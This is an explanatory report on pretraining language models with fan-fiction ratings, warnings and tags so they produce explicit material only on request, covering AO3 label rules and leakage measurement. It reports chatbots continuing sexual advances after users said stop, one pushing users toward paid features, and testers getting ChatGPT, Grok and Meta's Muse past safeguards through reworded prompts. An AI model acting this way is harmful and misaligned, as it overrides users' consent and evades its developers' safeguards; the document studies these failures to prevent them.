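# Using fan-fiction ratings, warnings and tags in pretraining so that language models write explicit material only on request

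## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting how a text continues. Suppose a user asks one for a romantic story about two colleagues who fall in love while working late. The first page is what the user had in mind, but on the second the story becomes an anatomically detailed sex scene. The user never asked for that, though nothing in the request ruled it out.

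One proposed remedy is to pretrain language models on stories together with the ratings, warnings and tags that fan-fiction writers give them. The aim is for a model to associate explicit writing with the labels that mark it, and to produce it only when someone sets those labels.

In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) examined 35,105 negative app-store reviews of Replika and found 800 in which users complained of unwelcome sexual behaviour by the chatbot. In 93 of those, the behaviour resembled a sales tactic, with the chatbot enticing people towards paid features. Replika is also designed as a companion, not a story-writer. The reviews show that unrequested sexual text reaches users, but they can't show how often this happens or whether the way the model learned to write is the cause.

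Many other users do want explicit fiction. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) classified 573,453 English-language conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. About a third involved a request for fiction, and 27% of those were sexually explicit. The real share is probably higher, because the classifier missed roughly three in ten of the explicit conversations that the researchers found by hand. But 2% of the people asking for fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations, so the figures are weak evidence about ChatGPT users in general. They do show that one system receives many requests for both explicit and non-explicit fiction.

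### Why a text predictor drifts into a sex scene

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. These are called conditional probabilities because they depend on the earlier tokens. For example, "kissed" is rare in English overall but fairly likely after "she leaned in and". The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

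The probabilities come mostly from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts each token in an enormous body of text, and the training procedure compares each prediction with the token that came next. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one in two and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to reduce the penalty. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is suitable, so the model learns to predict a sex scene wherever the training text makes one likely.

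Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant, using sample dialogues and judgements about which answers are better. Developers can teach restraint at this stage, but it covers only the final 1% of training tokens, according to *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Some evidence also suggests that what a model learns earlier survives post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of writing about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Extra documents about good behaviour cut the models' score for misaligned conduct from 45% to 9%, and post-training weakened the effects of such documents without removing them. The experiment did not involve sex scenes, but it gives a reason to look for a remedy in pretraining.

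The problem in the office romance is its register, the kind of writing that a situation calls for. A wedding toast and a police statement can describe the same couple in different registers. Here the word refers mainly to how sexually explicit or graphic a text is. Register is separate from subject. Two colleagues can fall in love in a story fit for a school library or in one too explicit for it, and the first pages of the two stories may look the same.

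Castillo and colleagues offer a toy version of the problem. Imagine that all the training text comes from either Wikipedia or Reddit, and that nothing marks which is which. The model's prediction is then a weighted average of how a Wikipedia page would continue and how a Reddit post would continue, and the weights depend on the text so far. A few Reddit-like sentences tip the weights, and the output slides into the manner of Reddit. With registers in place of websites, the formula for the romance is:

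P(sex scene next | text so far) = P(sex scene next | text so far, explicit story) × P(explicit story | text so far) + P(sex scene next | text so far, other story) × P(other story | text so far)

An example with invented numbers shows how the drift happens. Suppose one romance in ten in the training data is explicit, and that at this point in the plot an explicit story moves on to a sex scene 60% of the time, and any other story 1% of the time. The chance of a sex scene is then 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 7%. Now the model happens to write a sentence about a hand on a thigh, of a kind three times as common in explicit stories as in others. The odds that this is an explicit story rise from 1:9 to 3:9. A second such sentence makes the odds even, at 9:9, and raises the chance of a sex scene to about 30%. The model's own output caused this increase without further input from the user, and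 once the scene begins, every line of it raises the odds further.

The weight on "explicit story" is an inferred label, which is the model's estimate, from the text so far, of which register it is in. A fixed label comes from outside the story and stays in force while the model writes. If a fixed label marks the story as not explicit, the weights drop out of the formula and only the one-in-a-hundred term remains, however warm the scene has become. Strictly, what remains is the rate among non-explicit stories that have become this warm, which may well be more than one in a hundred. The proposal is attractive because the fixed label replaces the model's estimate, but it assumes that the model has learned both kinds of story well and conditions fully on the label.

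### Fan fiction as a source of labels

*Trigger Warnings* (2022) defines fan fiction as amateur writing inspired by existing works such as novels, cartoons and manga. Archive of Our Own (AO3) is a public online archive of fan fiction where writers give each story a rating, content warnings and their own tags. It held more than 11 million works when Gizmodo published a fan-fiction writer's account of discovering that text generators had been trained on stories posted there.

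Training data probably already includes a good deal of fan fiction, and the proposal would put labels in front of it. In conditional training, each text in the training data carries a label, and the model learns what sort of text follows each label. The label, called a control token, is either a special symbol or a short piece of ordinary text. Korbak and colleagues tried this in 2023 with labels for good and bad sentences, and Dearnaley's *How to Control an LLM's Behavior* (2023) extended the idea to labels for text that is or isn't safe for work. AO3 would supply labels in several grades that human writers have already applied to fiction.

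Putting labels in front of pretraining text is no longer unusual. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical account of a large model, describes adding a readable line to each training example that gives its content type, language, domain and source. The developers wanted the model to learn faster, since a document is easier to predict when its language and type are given. At first they penalised prediction errors on both the label line and the text. Later they counted only errors on the text, hypothesising that the model had by then learned to use the line. A rating would be one more field in such a line, but it would have to keep explicit material out of a story, which is much more demanding than speeding up learning.

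### The argument in seven premises

The proposal is that developers who want a model to write explicit material only on request should pretrain it on stories with their fan-fiction labels attached. The proposal depends on all of the following claims.

1. **People can tell requested explicit content from unrequested.** The office romance looks clear-cut. A user who asks for a "steamy" office romance has asked for something, and it is less obvious what.
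2. **Archive labels express that difference.** A rating describes a finished story to people deciding whether to open it. The proposal needs it to stand in for what a user has agreed to read.
3. **The labels are accurate enough.** A perfect imitator would copy the writers' mistakes too. If four in a hundred stories under a mild rating contained a sex scene, then about four in a hundred of the model's mild stories would as well.
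4. **A model can learn to write according to a label.**
5. **The label holds when the story so far points elsewhere.** This is the case of the hand on the thigh. A label that works on a blank page and gives way on page two would be of little use, since page two is where the trouble starts.
6. **Some procedure can turn a user's request into the right label.** Users write "something sweet for my sister's birthday". They do not write "General Audiences".
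7. **This works better than removing explicit text from the data.** Removal is simpler, and a model that has never read a sex scene should have trouble writing one.

Most of these ideas can fail partially, and the failures add up. The most important measure is the leakage rate, the share of outputs that contain explicit material even though the label or the request excludes it. Suppose a system sets the wrong label on 5% of innocent requests and the model writes a sex scene each time, and that the model also writes one for 2% of the correctly labeled requests. Users would then get an unwanted sex scene in response to about 7% of innocent requests, and better training of the model could reduce that by only about 2 percentage points.

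The comparison with removal is somewhat independent of the other ideas on the list, because a developer could accept all of those and still delete the explicit stories if few of the product's users wanted them. Labeling is worth the extra work only when the same model has to serve both users who ask for sex scenes and users who don't.

### The missing direct test

A good direct test would be to pretrain three copies of one model on the same archive: one with the labels, one without them, and one with the explicit stories removed. Researchers would then ask each copy for stories that don't call for explicit material and count the sex scenes. They would also ask for explicit stories, to check that the labelled copy could still write them.

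As of early December 2026, no published model appears to have completed even the first third of the proposal, which is to train on fan-fiction labels and then count how often the model writes explicit text unrequested. Several models come close.

*Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, an undated description on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, comes closest to the proposal. It puts descriptive tags in front of pretraining examples and cites work-safety tags and film ratings as precedents, which are similar to AO3's ratings but not the same. NovelAI sells access to fiction-writing models that use similar labels. According to its user guide *Advanced: Special Symbols*, a story can open with a bracketed line for author, title, tags and genre, in a format that matches the company's training data. A "Style: SFW" (safe for work) label is supposed to make the model "more likely to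 stay clean", but the guide gives no figure for the size of the effect.

Hobbyists working in Japanese have built parts of what the proposal describes. Wanabi-Novelist-12B, a novel-writing model, has the kind of rating switch the proposal calls for, with the settings "general" and "R18". The hosting company's summary, Featherless AI's *Wanabi-Novelist-12B* (2026), puts the training data at about 24,000 web novels and 7,000 texts from the Aozora Bunko collection, but gives no count of R18 passages written under the general setting. A second model on the same host accepts an explicitness score from 0 to 3, but by Featherless AI's description its maker trained it only on explicit texts, so it has no non-explicit style to keep to. A Hugging Face user, susurofu, trained a small model on about 100,000 fan-fiction short stories with labels for type, title, genre and keywords, but not rating. All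 three makers started from an existing model and trained it further, so even a careful count of explicit passages written under a general setting would not have shown whether the method works in pretraining.

Most academic work on AO3's labels has used them for other purposes. Qiao and Pope (2022), in *Content Rating Classification for Fan Fiction*, predicted the rating from the text, the reverse of what the proposal needs. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) used the warnings to study recommendations and collected no story text.

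An older experiment hints that a rating may have less effect as a story gets longer, which could be a problem for the proposal. In *Don't forget to Tag me!*, Crivelli (2020) trained the early language model GPT-2 further on plot summaries with various labels attached, and measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Genre helped more than any other single label, but its influence shrank once the model also had a plot outline or the previous paragraph. This is unsurprising, since a paragraph of a murder mystery already reveals the genre. However, Crivelli's labels matched their texts, and the worry in premise 5 is about labels that contradict the text.

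Cost probably explains part of the gap, because testing each variant requires pretraining another model. Interest was also slow to build. Dearnaley's later essay *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise* describes a two-year lull in academic papers on this kind of training after the 2023 experiment by Korbak and colleagues.

The case for fan-fiction labels therefore has to be pieced together from studies of how fans use the labels, attempts to predict them from text, and conditional-training experiments that labelled text by toxicity, web address or general topic. The toxicity experiments need particular care. Hardly anyone wants a model to write toxic text well, so those experiments could count as successful if the model merely avoided it. A model for fiction has to avoid explicit material unless a user asks for it, and then write it competently.

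## When explicit content counts as unrequested

The first premise is that people can tell requested explicit content from unrequested. Most people would agree about the office romance, but to check the premise on less obvious examples, researchers need a definition that would usually lead two readers of the same conversation to the same verdict.

Here, a passage counts as unrequested explicit content if all of these conditions hold:

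1. The passage describes sexual acts or bodily injury in graphic detail.
2. Nothing the user had written up to that point called for such detail, and neither did any setting the user had agreed to.
3. The user was not trying to obtain the passage by roundabout means.

The second condition draws partly on affirmative consent, an idea Namvarpour and colleagues take from feminist writing and apply to chatbots. Affirmative consent has to be voluntary, informed, revertible, specific and unburdensome. "Specific" means that a request for a kiss doesn't cover whatever might follow. "Revertible" means that a request no longer applies once the user writes "stop".

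The definition doesn't depend on the user's feelings. Someone may enjoy a sex scene they never asked for, or dislike one they did ask for. Namvarpour and colleagues were studying harassment, so they looked for unwelcome sexual behaviour that makes a person feel offended, humiliated or intimidated. That test wouldn't work for a pretraining experiment, where there may be no user to offend and researchers have to score the output from the text alone.

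Choosing a setting that permits explicit material doesn't always amount to requesting it. AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which a language model writes what happens after each move the player types. According to *What are the AI Safety Settings?*, a help page from the game's developer, Latitude, players can choose between Safe, Moderate and Mature. The Mature level, for adults only, lifts the limits on both sexual and violent material. A player who chooses it for bloodier battles has accepted some risk of a sex scene but hasn't asked for one, whereas a player who opens a mode sold as erotic role-play has requested explicit material.

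People often report three other failures under the same headlines, and each needs a different remedy.

| Failure | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested content | A mild romance turns into a sex scene | A model that keeps to the register of the request |
| Manipulation | A user words a prompt so that the safeguards miss what it will produce | Safeguards that withstand such prompts |
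| Forbidden content | A user openly asks for something the company bans, and gets it | Refusal |
| Ineligible user | A minor asks for explicit material, and the service supplies it | Age checks |

Labels in pretraining are meant to prevent unrequested explicit content. A model that followed its label perfectly would still write a sex scene for a minor who had lied about their age, because the label would be "explicit". But minors can also receive explicit content they didn't request. In the Replika study, 21 of the 800 reviewers identified themselves as minors, and some of them complained that the chatbot had started flirting with them. Labels are aimed at unrequested content like this, but an age check would have helped as well.

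A case from September 2026 belongs elsewhere in the table because the users had asked for sexual images, whether or not Microsoft's Copilot should have produced them. Cox (2026), in *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts*, reported that contractors who review Copilot prompts were seeing a large number of these requests.

### Hard cases

Suppose a user asks for a slow romance, and thirty pages in, many readers of the genre would expect a sex scene. An explicit scene would still be unrequested. If readers' expectations counted as requests, the definition would excuse the failure it is meant to catch, which is a model writing explicit scenes because they tend to come next in similar stories. Asking for a romance also doesn't imply asking for explicit sex, since many romances leave it out. The scene would count as requested if the user had named a kind of writing that contains explicit sex by its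 ordinary meaning, such as erotica.

A request for a "steamy" story may or may not be asking for explicit content, and it would be a mistake to classify it as either. Researchers could mark such requests as ambiguous and publish the failure rate with and without them, so that readers can see how much it depends on how the wording is interpreted. If 20 stories in 1,000 contained a clearly unrequested explicit scene and another 30 contained one after an ambiguous request, the rate would be 2% without the ambiguous cases and 5% with them.

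Role-play is harder because the request changes with every message. If a user flirts and the model answers with a graphic description of sex, that reply is unrequested, because the user asked only for flirting. If the user then answers in kind, they have asked for more of the same, and later replies at that level don't count as unrequested. If they change the subject or carry on with the plot, they haven't asked for more. The rule covers only the step into explicit material, so the model can still take the lead with the plot, for example by introducing a rival or starting a fire. Role-play would be dull if it never did.

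Violence is part of the subject of a war story. Someone who asks for a story set in a field hospital has asked for wounds, but perhaps not for an amputation described cut by cut. If a user doesn't say how explicit a love story should be, it is reasonable to assume "not explicit", but assuming "no injuries" for a war story would be wrong. Somebody has to choose a default level of violence, such as what a general adult reader would expect from a war novel. Unless the user gives more detail, such as that the story is for a class of twelve-year-olds, two careful readers could disagree about whether graphic violence was requested, so any measured rate of unrequested graphic violence will be less reliable than one for sex.

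In the last case, the user asks about sex but not for erotic writing. Suppose a patient asks when it is safe to have sex after a hip replacement. A useful answer names body parts and positions, which is acceptable, but a model that gives the same advice as a seduction scene has failed, because the patient didn't ask for one.

A list of forbidden words can't distinguish between those two answers. Replika used simple keyword detection to reserve sexual topics for paying customers, according to Namvarpour and colleagues, and one reviewer complained of being unable even to mention a problem that was "somewhat sexual". Word lists also miss explicit writing that avoids the listed words. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), AI Dungeon once had an optional "safe mode" that removed suggestions containing certain words, and some players found that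 it improved the erotic writing because the model turned to analogies and euphemisms. A person or a well-tested classifier has to assess the passage in context.

The Replika study gives some evidence of how well people agree on such judgements. Two annotators independently sorted 500 reviews by whether they complained of sexual harassment, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.994, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This was an easy task because the reviewers had already stated their complaint. When annotators sorted the complaints into finer types, such as persistent advances or failed safety features, they needed three rounds of practice and discussion, and kappa in the final round ranged from 0.64 to 1.0. The premise therefore looks safe for clear cases but is unproven for others. A closer test would give several people the same transcripts and ask each to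 mark where the unrequested material begins, but nobody appears to have published one.

### Failures that users reported

The oldest well-documented case is AI Dungeon. Latitude, a startup in Utah, launched the game in December 2019 on a freely available model from OpenAI, and it gained 100,000 players in its first month. Wired reported that some players complained that the game brought up sex when they hadn't. In one example, players tried to travel by mounting a dragon, and the model apparently continued with the sexual meaning of "mount". This fits the definition well because the players had typed an ordinary move in an adventure game and got a sexual scene. Within days of the launch, Latitude's cofounder Nick Walton acknowledged that several players had sent him examples that left them "feeling deeply uncomfortable".

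Other players valued the game for its sexual writing, so the only available figure is hard to interpret. In April 2021 a player exploited a security flaw to download several hundred thousand adventures created over four days. He searched 188,000 of them and found that 31% contained words suggesting explicit sex. That figure combines scenes players wanted with scenes they didn't. It probably also omits some unwanted scenes, because players could delete a suggestion they disliked and steer the story elsewhere. Latitude declined to give Wired any figures of its own.

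The game also failed in a much more serious way. In 2021 OpenAI found that some players were typing words that led the game to produce sexual stories about children. Those players had asked for forbidden content. Latitude responded with a blocklist. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, it was meant to stop users from nudging the model towards such material and to stop the model from producing it in response. The filter raised many false alarms, including a warning to one player who mentioned an "8-year-old laptop".

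Latitude later explained the problem in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, a help page that apologises to players. Members of the community had discovered unsafe text in the data that Latitude used for fine-tuning, the further training that adapted OpenAI's model to the game. Latitude removed the text and trained a new model. It then found that OpenAI's underlying model had also learned from unsafe text, so the game kept inserting such content into players' stories, and the automatic system banned some players for passages they hadn't written. This supports the idea that the cause can lie in pretraining, in which case cleaning up the later stages won't remove it. However, Latitude had a reason to share the blame, and it published no experiment to support its account. A simpler contributing cause was that OpenAI exempted Latitude from the content filters it required most customers to use.

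The bans also show why the definition has to depend on who introduced each passage. A system that checks only the finished story can't distinguish a player who asked for a scene from one who was trying to get away from it.

There are far more complaints about Replika, though with less detail about each. Namvarpour and colleagues began with 154,315 English-language reviews from the US Google Play store, dating from September 2017 to October 2023. They discarded the very short and very long ones and kept those that a program classified as negative. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment, and human annotators rejected 240 as mistakes. The remaining 800 are about 0.5% of the original reviews. The true number of complaints is probably higher, because the discarded long reviews may well have included some of the most detailed complaints,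 and nobody checked most of the reviews that the model didn't flag.

The researchers sorted the complaints by what had happened, and a single review could fall into several categories. In 177 reviews, the chatbot kept making advances after the user had objected, sometimes with a plain "no" or "stop". These are the study's clearest cases of unrequested content, because the user had refused it. In 106, Replika sent sexual pictures nobody had asked for or pressed users for pictures of themselves. In 79, the sexual talk began unusually early, in one case within five minutes. But 317 of the reviews, or about 40%, were too brief to show what had led up to the incident, so the definition cannot be applied to them.

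A further 85 complaints, the most directly relevant to the proposal, described safety features that hadn't worked. Replika let users choose a relationship, such as friend, mentor or romantic partner. That choice is an agreed setting under the definition, and it resembles a fixed label. One user picked the "brother" option specifically to prevent advances and received them anyway. Another paid for "romantic partner" and complained that the chatbot then acted out an assault. The second user had asked for romance, and perhaps for some sexual content, but not for an assault. Evidently, a product can offer the right setting with little effect on what the model writes.

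To find the cause of the complaints, Namvarpour and colleagues compared their dates with changes to the app. Complaints increased after Replika moved from scripted replies to generative models in 2020, and again from September 2022, when the app's characters became able to send selfies, including erotic ones. They peaked at 2.97% of the month's reviews in December 2022, when the company extended erotic selfies to male characters. The press took up the story just after this, so publicity can't explain the peak. After Italy's data protection authority barred the company from using Italian users' data, the developers restricted sexual features and complaints fell sharply.

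Timing alone doesn't prove a cause, and several things changed at once. Replika's model had also learned from user feedback, which the researchers suspect came disproportionately from young men, who are more inclined to start offensive conversations with chatbots. Still, the largest changes in the complaints followed product decisions. Better labels in the pretraining data would not stop a company from building a feature that sends erotic selfies to people who want a friend.

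### Failures that testers provoked

The best-known cases of 2026 came from people deliberately trying to make the model fail, which affects whether the content counts as unrequested. In June, The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026) relayed a BBC report that researchers at a British AI security company had found that small changes to prompts could get sexualised and graphically violent images past ChatGPT's filters. OpenAI replied that it had added safeguards "against this type of prompt". IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images* (2026) also attributed the images to modified prompts.

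A month later the same technique worked on Grok, the chatbot from SpaceXAI. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) called it a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards, but added that the prompt never explicitly requested sexual or violent content. Judged by the prompt's wording alone, the images would count as unrequested.

The third condition in the definition is meant for cases like this. The researchers kept the prompt because of what it produced, and someone who wanted only what it literally describes would have had little reason to word it that way. The June reports therefore count as manipulation. The Grok report is slightly less clear, because Mindgard, the security firm that did the testing, also found that Grok would produce images of nude women or bloody body parts "with little to no instructions". If ordinary users could get such images by accident,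 the images would be unrequested. Axios' description does not indicate how often that happens. All of these cases involve pictures, so they have little bearing on how a model learns to write stories.

Meta's chatbot Muse is a harder case, because the user and the model both contributed to the explicit content. *No One Is Like This* (Cole, November 2026) describes a test by Vanniall, an adult performer whose fans had told her that they practised talking to her with chatbots. She posed as one of those fans and asked Muse to play her in a meeting at a convention. Muse agreed, but when she told it that the character shouldn't say no to anything, it refused and said it would keep to a friendly meeting. She explained that it was an adult convention and suggested that Muse look up what she would consent to. Muse refused again, saying that her professional work didn't amount to personal consent,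 but it was willing to create a "fictional" character indistinguishable from her. The role-play became sexually explicit, and by Cole's account Muse said yes to every advance and escalated it.

Most of this was requested. The supposed fan made sexual advances, which called for some kind of sexual reply. Meta's rules also allowed explicit conversation in general. *Meta autorise son IA à envoyer des sextos* (Loupia, 2026) reported in October that the company stood by such exchanges on Muse, which is for adults only. Only what Muse added beyond each advance was unrequested, and measuring that would require comparing every reply with the message before it. Manipulation is also a factor, since Vanniall reworded her request after the refusals, although Cole describes the prompting as light.

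The definition leaves out what was probably worst about the episode. Vanniall chose the scenario because a drunken fan had recently grabbed her at a real convention and tried to pull her towards the bathrooms, and she wanted to know whether Muse would discourage such a person. She objected on behalf of the woman being imitated, who would not be there to object in an ordinary conversation between Muse and a fan. A model that wrote explicit material only at the user's request would not protect her from a fan who requested it.

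### What the failure rate should count

A leakage rate can be measured per reply, per story or per user, and the choice can greatly change the result. Suppose that 0.5% of a model's replies contain unrequested explicit material, and that a story takes 20 replies. If failures are independent, the chance that a story contains at least one is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. For someone who writes ten such stories, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. A developer could truthfully report a rate of 0.5% even if most of its regular users had received unrequested explicit material.

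Real failures probably aren't independent, because one explicit reply makes the next more likely. Suppose there are 1,000 stories of 20 replies each, and ten of the stories go wrong, each with ten explicit replies. That is 100 bad replies out of 20,000, which is again 0.5%, but only 1% of the stories are affected. The rate per reply is the same in both cases, though users would much prefer the second.

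The story is the most useful main unit for measuring leakage, because archive ratings apply to whole works and one unwanted scene is enough to spoil a story for the person who asked for it. The leakage rate would then be the share of stories with at least one explicit passage, among stories for which the user had not asked for explicit material. If a user asks for such material halfway through, only the part before the request should count. Longer stories give a model more chances to fail, so researchers should compare models on stories of the same length and record how far in the first failure occurs.

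Even when the unit is the whole story, it can be judged by its overall tone or by its most explicit content. Latitude's *Voyage Community Guidelines*, for a newer product, base a world's rating on its overall tone and themes, so a single element doesn't decide it. In the guidebook for AI Dungeon, any mention of higher-rated content raises the rating of the whole scenario. The AI Dungeon rule is better for measuring leakage, because under the Voyage rule a gentle 20-page romance with one graphic paragraph could still pass as gentle.

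A rate per user is also useful because a few people can produce most of the fiction, as in the ChatGPT conversations that Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh studied. If those people mostly generated detective stories with no unwanted sex scenes, the rate per story would be low even if many occasional users had received one.

None of the public figures is a leakage rate by any of these measures. The 31% from AI Dungeon is a share of stories, but it includes those whose players wanted sex. The Replika percentages are shares of app-store reviews, which most users never write and annoyed users are more likely to write. The reports on Muse, ChatGPT and Grok describe what testers managed to produce, but don't count the ordinary conversations in which nothing explicit appeared. Companies are in a much better position to measure the rate. Microsoft already had contractors reading what people typed into Copilot,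 and a similar review of a few thousand randomly chosen stories, with the users' permission, would be enough for a first estimate.

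## What fan-fiction ratings, warnings and tags mean

The second premise is that archive labels distinguish requested from unrequested explicit content. AO3 created its labels for a slightly different purpose, to help people choose what to read. In an early explanation of its warnings, AO3 wrote that they should let readers browse with reasonable confidence of avoiding certain material. Whether the same labels could indicate to a model what a user has asked for depends on what each label means, and several mean less than their names suggest.

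The Organization for Transformative Works (OTW), a non-profit that relies on fan volunteers, runs the archive. The archive had reached 10 million users and 17 million works by spring 2026, according to AO3 (2026). Under its *Content Policy*, AO3 does not remove a story merely because it is offensive, so readers depend on labels to avoid what they don't want to see. According to an AO3 post on tags, every work must have a rating, an archive warning, a language and a fandom (the book, show, game or other source it draws on). All other labels are optional.

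If the office romance were fan fiction about an invented television series, its header might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rating | Mature |
| Archive warnings | No Archive Warnings Apply; Creator Chose Not To Use Archive Warnings |
| Fandom | The Late Desk (TV) |
| Category | F/M |
| Relationship | Ines Varga/Tom Adeyemi |
| Characters | Ines Varga, Tom Adeyemi |
| Additional tags | Slow Burn, Coworkers, Pining, they only hold hands I promise, ok so chapter 9 happened, more tags to come |
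| Language | English |

The writer chose every entry. The middle of the header is easy to read. "F/M" means that the romance is between a woman and a man. The slash between the names marks a couple, whereas an ampersand would mark a friendship. The additional tags, called freeform tags here, include "Slow Burn", which means that the romance develops slowly, and "Pining", which means that one character longs for another from a distance. The rating and the warnings follow rules that a reader couldn't guess from the words, even though they look simpler.

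### Ratings are upper limits

AO3's *Terms of Service FAQ* defines five ratings:

| Rating | What the story may contain | Notice before opening |
|---|---|---|
| General Audiences | Content suitable for all ages | No |
| Teen And Up Audiences | Content that may be inappropriate for children under 13 | No |
| Mature | Adult themes, less graphic than in Explicit stories | Yes |
| Explicit | Detailed sex scenes, graphic violence or other explicit themes | Yes |
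| Not Rated | Anything, because the writer has chosen no rating | Yes |

The only rule AO3 enforces between the ratings in this table is that a story with graphic sex, graphic violence or other detailed adult content can't be rated General or Teen. Writers decide for themselves between General and Teen, and between Mature and Explicit. AO3 would also have accepted an Explicit rating for the office romance. Anyone who opens a Mature, Explicit or Not Rated story sees a notice and has to agree to continue, although registered users can turn the notice off.

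The enforced boundary is therefore the most promising one for a model to learn. The difference between Mature and Explicit may still be informative on average, but writers judge it differently.

AO3's *Spotlight on Policy & Abuse* (2025) explains that ratings mean "may contain", not "must contain", so a writer can rate a story Explicit even if nobody in it kisses. Writers can't rate chapters separately, and the rating has to cover the most intense content in the whole work, so one explicit scene in chapter nine of an office romance rules out a General or Teen rating for the whole story.

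The proposal mainly needs the rating to set an upper limit, since leakage means exceeding one. The rating is much looser as a lower limit. If only one of the romance's twelve chapters contains a sex scene, roughly eleven-twelfths of the text under its "Mature" label is mild. A model would correctly learn that such stories are mild most of the time, so a user who set the label to get a sex scene might wait a long while for it.

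A high rating, like AI Dungeon's Mature setting, is thus closer to permission than to a request. Ratings also don't distinguish sex from violence. A story can be Explicit because of a long torture scene, a detailed sex scene or both, so a model that had learned only from ratings couldn't reliably write bloody battles without sex.

AO3 doesn't check labels before a story appears. Its Policy & Abuse committee, a small team of volunteers, examines a work only after someone reports it, and handling a report can take several months. The volunteers have to see the passage themselves. If someone reports an 80,000-word story with only the note "contains rape" and the volunteers can't easily find the scene, they ask for details and close the case if none arrive. When they agree that a General or Teen rating is too low, they ask the writer to change it, and if the writer doesn't, they set the story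 to Not Rated. They don't delete stories for wrong labels, they rarely penalise the writers, and they never require a lower rating.

AO3 enforces its rules on ratings and warnings lightly, and it acknowledges that wrong ones are a problem on the site. Researchers can't learn from the rules how common they are, so they have to measure it.

### Archive warnings name four kinds of content

A rating indicates how intense a story is, while an archive warning names something in it. There are four:

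- Graphic Depictions of Violence covers gore and violence that the story describes in detail.
- Major Character Death applies when a character who matters in the story is dead by the end of it.
- Rape/Non-Con covers sexual activity that a character clearly doesn't consent to.
- Underage Sex covers sexual activity involving characters under 18.

Passing references don't require a warning, and AO3 lets the writer decide borderline cases, such as unclear consent. The field also accepts two other entries, and the office romance has both. "No Archive Warnings Apply" normally means the story contains none of the four, or at most mentions them briefly. "Creator Chose Not To Use Archive Warnings" means it may contain any of them.

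AO3 allows this apparently contradictory combination and gives precedence to the choice not to warn. Some writers use both to signal that they see nothing to warn about but that others might disagree. AO3 tells readers not to guess at such intentions. The header of the office romance therefore gives no assurance about death, rape, violence or underage sex. A script that marked the story as safe because the field contained "No Archive Warnings Apply" would have misread it.

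A story marked only "No Archive Warnings Apply" can still be correctly rated Explicit, because none of the four warnings covers a detailed sex scene between two consenting adults. A label for sexual explicitness therefore has to come from the rating or from freeform tags.

Unlike the other warnings, the Underage Sex warning would be used to exclude stories from training, because no label should make a model write sexual content about minors. It would miss some of these stories, because writers can choose not to warn, and because the committee assumes a character is an adult if the story gives no sign of their age, even if the same character is a child in the original work. A careful developer would also have to discard or examine the adult-rated stories whose writers chose not to warn. Older copies of the archive use the warning's earlier name, "Underage", which AO3 (2024) announced it would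 replace automatically on existing works.

### Missing information is not a mild label

AO3 treats "Not Rated" as potentially the highest rating, since an unrated story could be anything from a sweet first meeting in a coffee shop to extremely graphic sex. It advises readers who want to avoid explicit stories to exclude Not Rated along with Mature and Explicit. It also advises readers who want to avoid content covered by one of the four warnings to exclude stories whose writers chose not to warn.

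Stories go unrated for different reasons. Some writers never change the default, which is Not Rated, and others aren't sure which rating fits. AO3 also suggests Not Rated to writers who have one explicit chapter in an otherwise gentle story and don't want to rate the whole story Mature or Explicit. The committee also changes stories to Not Rated when they are too graphic for their General or Teen rating. These last two practices add explicit stories to the category, though how many is unclear from AO3's rules.

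A developer who files unrated stories under General, the mildest rating, can introduce errors even when writers make none. Suppose a developer has 1,000 stories rated General, none with a sex scene, and 200 unrated stories, 60 of which have one. If the developer files the unrated stories under General, 60 of the 1,200 stories with that label, or 5%, contain a sex scene. A model that imitated this data perfectly would write a sex scene in 5% of its "General" stories.

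Discarding the 200 stories would avoid this but waste text. If the developer kept them without a label line, the model would learn to write explicit scenes fairly often when no label is present, so users who specify nothing might get them. Keeping "Not Rated" as a separate label seems better. The model would learn that about 30% of such stories contain a sex scene, the stories wouldn't add explicit scenes to the mild labels, and the product would never set "Not Rated" when writing for a user.

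AO3 lets writers choose not to warn, partly so that they can keep a plot twist secret. If many writers use this option to hide a death, the stories labelled Major Character Death will mostly be those whose writers didn't mind revealing it in advance. A model could learn from these stories how to write deaths that readers expect, and have fewer labelled examples of surprising ones. Sex scenes are probably less affected, because the rating can warn of adult content without revealing who sleeps with whom.

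### How volunteers organise freeform tags

Writers choose ratings and warnings from short lists, but they can type anything as a freeform tag, such as "Slow Burn", "slowburn" or "the slowest burn". AO3 suggests existing tags as they type, and volunteers called tag wranglers work out which new tags mean the same thing.

For *Fandom, Folksonomies and Creativity*, Price (2019) interviewed two of these volunteers by email. One explained that each new tag goes to the wranglers responsible for the story's fandom, who can make it a standard tag, link it to an existing standard tag as a synonym, or leave it alone because it is too individual to help anyone search. A general idea usually has to appear in several writers' tags before it becomes standard. Tags can also form groups. In an example from AO3 (2011), searching for "Batman - All Media Types" brings up stories about the comics and the films,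 while searching for the comics alone leaves out the films. AO3's *Wrangling Guidelines* still use this arrangement of broader and narrower tags.

The volunteers who make these links cannot change, add or remove tags on a writer's story, so the writer's own words remain on the page. AO3 (2023) reported that volunteers handled more than 4.85 million tags in 2022, an average of over 10,500 per volunteer.

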